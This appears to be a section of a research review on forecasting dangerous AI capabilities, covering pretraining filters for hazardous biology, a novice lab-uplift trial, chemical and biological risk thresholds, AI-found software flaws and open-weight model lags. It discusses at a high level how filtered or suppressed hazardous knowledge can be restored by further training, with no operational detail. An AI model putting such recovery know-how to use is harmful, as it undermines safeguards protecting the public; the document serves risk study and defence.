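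O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer can remove hazardous knowledge and keep everything else. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. The stronger version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and kept those that seemed harmless.

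The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 25 in every column.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP biology, all questions | Without the 405 guessable questions | Options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Weaker filter | 44.8 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Stronger filter | 43.2 | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

The filtered models scored at or barely above chance when they couldn't compare answer options. When they could, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, even without the 405 guessable questions. That remaining lead probably came from a mixture of general biology knowledge and test-taking skill. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. On average across MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, compared with 55.5% for the model with the stronger filter and 57.9%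 for the model with the weaker one.

The filter might also have removed practice at answering biology questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. Lack of practice therefore doesn't seem to explain the lower scores.

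O'Brien and colleagues also trained the unfiltered model to suppress hazardous knowledge. This worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. That text didn't teach hazardous biology, so the knowledge was still in the model and only hard to reach. The filtered models, which lacked the knowledge, scored the same after the same training. They also held up much better than the suppressed model after training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a very large amount, and that an attacker who can train a model at all could train it for longer. They think collecting suitable papers may be the harder part.

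Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone puts in the prompt. In one test, Claude wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. The filter had lowered k, and the prompt raised it again. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test mostly measured reading and doesn't show that the models could have combined several papers into a plan.

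A model that can search the web may therefore find the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find the same information by searching without the model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the hard part is choosing the right papers and combining their findings.

Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Guessing earns 25%, so filtering removed a third of the lead over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code.

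Deciding which documents to remove from the training data was harder than expected. A classifier using Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at identifying hazardous documents in a trial, but adding it as a second check slightly raised the filtered model's WMDP score instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the trial documents, which a language model had written, didn't resemble real training data closely enough.

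These models were small or weak, but early evidence suggests that filtering still works as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest model, it reduced medical ability about as much as dividing the training computation by 7,000.

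But hazardous knowledge may be hard to separate from useful knowledge. In *DETER* (2026), training models of up to about a billion parameters against medical text during pretraining made the missing knowledge harder to restore. Training against whole medical documents also made the models worse at biology. Training against only the medical words did less damage but made the medical knowledge easier to restore. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities (those with both helpful and harmful uses) may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, including GRAM, its experimental method for controlling access to them.

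None of these experiments tested whether a model that reasons well could work out what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no training in step-by-step reasoning. A model can't deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about, but it might still use general knowledge of biology to diagnose a failed experiment. Testing a filtered reasoning model on the VCT would help show how much the test depends on specialized knowledge.

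### Beginners in a real laboratory

Written tests can't show whether a model helps a person do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their VCT scores.

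The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which isn't a significant difference.

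This result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results mostly favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added a statistical model that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI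 lowered the chance, to 2.62.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the steps in each task followed one another, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps.

One explanation for the modest benefit is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill as well as knowledge and reasoning. We can add this to the earlier formula as h, the chance that someone with a correct plan can carry it out:

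success = k × r × h

Suppose h is 0.1 for a beginner, and AI raises k × r from 0.6 to 0.9. The success rate then rises only from 6% to 9%, which is about two more successes in a group of 77. A large improvement in information would be very hard to detect in a trial like this one.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. Belief in AI's usefulness also fell over time in the group with access to AI and rose in the group without access.

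But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique, yet beginners did much better at it than the researchers expected. It was also the task where AI seemed to help most. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of people without AI. The models' knowledge or reasoning fell short in this task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

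An expert could have rejected the bad suggestions and asked better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain part of the gap between the trial and tests such as the VCT, whose questions come from experts and use technical language. A beginner also has to recognize a problem and describe it before a model can diagnose it. Using the models more didn't seem to help, since the heaviest users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

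Most of the models in the trial came out before July 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Repeating the trial with today's models would help show what held people back. If many more beginners completed the DNA task, the earlier models' errors were probably the main obstacle. If the models made far fewer errors and people still failed, a lack of hands-on skill would be the more likely explanation.

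### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has separate risk thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion about that model.

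The CB-1 judgment is consistent with the trial. It concerns models released about a year later and people with a basic technical background, which most of the trial's participants may have lacked.

The two thresholds seem to depend on different abilities. For a known weapon, the methods already exist, so a model could help mainly by recalling them, explaining them and finding mistakes. These tasks rely largely on stored and procedural knowledge, which filtering could reduce. A novel weapon would require judgment about which untested ideas might work. Filtering would probably help less there, because an expert could put the relevant papers in the prompt.

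An exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November supports this distinction. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Experts had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help, on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

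Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they couldn't have finished in time without the model. These impressions may be unreliable, since opinions in Hong and colleagues' trial changed with experience. The graders' estimate is better evidence, although saving time doesn't mean that the resulting plan would work.

Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new or important. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as more original than they were. The main problem seems closer to a weakness in reasoning than a lack of stored facts, since the model can find plenty of relevant material.

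Anthropic currently manages the risk by restricting access to its models' biology abilities, whether they come from knowledge or reasoning. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

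Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would show that a model has reached it. He also doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden improvement in advance. That concern seems reasonable if poor judgment is the models' main limitation. They already have much of the necessary knowledge, so better judgment alone could make them considerably more dangerous.

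## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from each share

Developers can restrict access to their strongest models, but not to a model that people have already downloaded. A forecast therefore has to estimate when smaller, downloadable models will gain a dangerous skill, as well as when the leading models will. The timing depends heavily on whether the skill is more like carrying out a procedure or recalling rare facts.

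### One skill, two forecasts

Suppose a model currently needs a trillion parameters to do some dangerous task reliably. Under the densing law, the size needed for a given benchmark score halves about every 3.3 months. If the dangerous task follows the same law, the size needed after t months is

N = 1,000 billion / 2^(t/3.3)

A tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halvings (log₂ 10), or about 11 months. The task would need 100 billion parameters after 11 months and 10 billion after 22, which is few enough to run on a good home computer.

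If the task depends on recalling obscure facts, Li's finding of no significant improvement at a fixed size is a better guide, and the task would still need a trillion parameters after 22 months. The data are also compatible with a slow decline in the number of parameters needed. A tenfold reduction would take about ten years at Li's central estimate and about four at the fast end of the confidence interval.

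| | Procedural ability | Recall of rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed after 11 months | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters needed after 22 months | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Effect of withholding data | Probably small | Large |
| Effect of adding a search tool | Probably small | Large |
| Main early warning | Scores on related tasks | Plans for larger models |

Withholding dangerous training data would do little to keep a model from learning a procedural skill, because harmless text teaches many of the same methods. A model that learns to debug ordinary programs, for example, learns much of what it needs to find security flaws. Withholding rare facts works better, as the biology filters showed, because a model can't deduce them.

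But a search tool can supply those facts, so the trillion-parameter requirement applies only to a model working from memory. A model with 10 billion parameters and web access might manage the task much sooner, if the facts are public and it searches for the right things.

The two kinds of skill also give different amounts of warning. Recall of obscure facts improves with size, so the announcement of a much larger model is itself a warning. A procedural skill can improve without any change in size, and a long task can become feasible while scores on its parts hardly change. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If the model improves to 99% per step, the attack succeeds 72% of the time, but scores on a test of single steps rise by only 9 points.

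Both forecasts could easily be wrong. The halving can't continue forever, since after five years the formula gives 3.4 million parameters, far too few for a broadly capable language model. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test dangerous skills, which may improve at a different rate.

The halving may also depend on continued improvement in the leading models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author disclaims expertise, suggests that small models improve mainly because developers train them on the output of ever-better large ones. If so, the trend would slow when the leading models stopped improving or their developers kept that output from others. The post accepts an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. If the size needed fell at that rate, a tenfold reduction would take about 25 months instead of 11.

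The forecast for rare facts assumes that nobody trains a small model on the facts the task requires. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, 10,000 such facts would fit in 45,000 parameters. Storing rare facts therefore requires a large model mainly when nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

### Finding flaws in software

An undiscovered software flaw is a little like an open problem in mathematics, because a model may have read the code but can't have read about the flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well AI systems find and fix such flaws. Independent security firms assessed 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners, and confirmed 90.6% of them. The model found flaws even in code that experts and automated tools had examined for years.

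Old code of this kind was probably in the model's training data, so the model may have known it well. That familiarity seems to help. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on repairing 190 known flaws and compared their results on flaws published before and after each model's release. Nearly all the models did worse on the later flaws. The researchers think the models knew the earlier programs better and found the right code sooner, even if they hadn't memorized the fixes. GPT-5.1-Codex started editing by step 6 on one earlier flaw, but on a later one it spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time.

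The date of the fix mattered less in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), which gave an agent the fixes for 100 Linux kernel flaws and had it try to trigger each flaw. At the highest reasoning setting, the agent succeeded on 22 of the 42 flaws fixed after its training data ended, and the study found no sign that the date affected success. Knowing the code may have been less of an advantage because a fix shows where the flaw is. But with so few cases, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

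Models can also find unknown flaws in current software. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents asked to reproduce known flaws found two new ones in the latest version of V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The researchers showed that an attacker could use one to run any code, and Chrome's reward program paid $20,000 for it. Much of V8 is older than the models, so this is stronger evidence that they can find unknown flaws than that they can do so in unfamiliar code.

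The type of flaw also affects success. The *Patch-to-PoC* agent did significantly worse on race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, and on errors in which a program uses memory it has already released. There is much less evidence about new types of flaw. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026), an analysis of attacks on previously unknown flaws, concludes that most of them follow familiar patterns. Finding a previously unknown flaw may therefore require recognizing a known pattern in new code, which combines procedural knowledge with some reasoning. Attackers have little need for new types of flaw if many flaws of known types remain undiscovered.

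### How far behind the open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have estimated how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 narrow tasks and several simulated networks, including one that takes 32 steps to attack. CAISI (2026) estimates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags across many abilities.

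| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow security tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated 32-step attack | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow security tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated 32-step attack | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall capability | 8 |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in security skills seems to have narrowed. Lbath and colleagues used twelve security benchmarks to estimate the gap at about 8 months.

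The next GLM model, GLM-5.3, caught up on finding flaws but not on exploiting them. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

GLM-5.3 also comes close to an experiment with pretraining held fixed. Its developer's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and its security skills grew faster than the developer expected. A larger model or more pretraining facts can't explain these gains, though post-training may have taught it some facts about security. The case also shows that developers can't rely on ordinary coding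 scores to predict a jump in security skills.

These lags don't directly test the forecast about size, because the leading open models are very large. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, is far too big to run on an ordinary computer, although an attacker could rent the necessary hardware.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, on about 4,000 recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 working on security problems. Its success rate at repairing flaws rose from 5.3% to 35.8%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34.4%, but it stayed well behind Sonnet on two other tests.

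Much of what the model learned looks like procedure. Before training, it typically submitted a fix after 16 steps without checking that the fix worked. Afterwards, it took 58 steps, explored the code and ran tests. A version trained only on Python, JavaScript and Go also improved in PHP and C. These results support both the forecast for procedural skills and the view that small models improve by imitating large ones, though the model was repairing flaws, which is a different task from finding them.

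So far, the rise in models' ability hasn't clearly made attacks faster. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 publicly recorded security flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier. But among flaws that attackers soon exploited, the typical delay between being publicly recorded and being listed as exploited has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not yet be using these models much, so forecasting harm takes more than forecasting what models can do.

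### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research differs from other dangerous capabilities because models that are good at it could speed up progress in all the others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of it, the ability to choose experiments and interpret the results. It has eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model or human expert only described each experiment, and the same coding agent ran it on a single graphics processor. Each attempt could use the processor for up to 40 hours.

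The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert attempt needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multipliers have doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final results have improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, they have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the best expert attempts. The newest models therefore reach a good result much faster than their predecessors, but their final results are only moderately better.

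The design prevents models from recalling the answers but not from recalling published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems themselves, kept them private, and tried to ensure that copying the solution to a similar problem wouldn't earn a high score. But the models could search the web, and they had probably been trained on far more papers than the 24 experts had read. The experts had 4 to 16 hours to review the literature beforehand.

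Published methods supplied most of the ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model rate the novelty of 540 submissions. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined known components, a few changed a component, and none contained an invented one. The experts' submissions had no invented components either, as 92% adjusted or combined existing methods and 8% changed a component.

Reasoning still seems to contribute a lot. With the same weights, Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. Some of that gain could come from better recall or more thorough searching. Giving every model and expert the same collection of papers, with no web access, would reduce differences in recall and searching, but they would still differ in what they already knew.

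The tasks are also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by at least half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

Other parts of research judgment seem to lag. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose new research, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions well but did much worse on specific approaches. This comparison penalizes good ideas that nobody happened to pursue, so it partly measures conformity.

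### One index or separate forecasts

A forecaster can extrapolate one index of overall capability and use it to predict each dangerous skill, or extrapolate each skill separately. An index uses many more results. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, as Epoch AI's component analysis found, so combining them reduces the effect of noise in any single test. The index also allows a rough forecast for a skill that researchers have measured only a few times.

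However, the conversion can change. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points after it. For a 14-point rise, the old rate predicts a 1.9-fold increase in the multiplier and the new rate predicts an 8.2-fold increase. The multiplier actually rose 8.2-fold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 (from 0.28 to 2.30), so a forecaster using the old rate would have badly underestimated the increase.

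A separate forecast would also have missed the acceleration, because the earlier trend, a doubling every 14 months, predicts only a 1.6-fold rise over the roughly nine months between the two models. The index captured only a little of the acceleration.

Forecasts can depend heavily on the conversion rate. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will surpass humans at nearly everything, had been built on the assumption that research taste doubles about every 8 index points. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted 4.6, the estimated chance of AI reaching that level before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the unmeasured parts of research taste improve just as quickly, and the results from TASTE and *IdeaTaste* make that doubtful.

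Forecasting each ability separately works better when abilities spread at different speeds. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lag was 8 months, but AISI found a lag of 5 months on narrow security tasks, so defenders who relied on the overall figure would have been too confident about those tasks. GLM-5.3's results show that even finding flaws and exploiting them can need separate forecasts.

Such a forecast has had one small test. In July 2026, AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months implied that an open model would match Mythos Preview, from April, between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August. Lbath and colleagues reported that it succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts on a test of building attacks on web browsers, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. CAISI's 8-month lag would have implied a match in December.

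This is weak evidence for separate forecasts. It concerns one benchmark, and AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the jump in April. The 8-month estimate by Lbath and colleagues also covers only security and would have been just as late as CAISI's.

The case for separate forecasts is stronger for dangerous skills that depend on rare facts. A small model can gain many points on an overall index by improving at mathematics and coding, without getting any better at recalling rare facts. A forecaster who relied on the index would then expect such a skill too early, unless the model could look the facts up.
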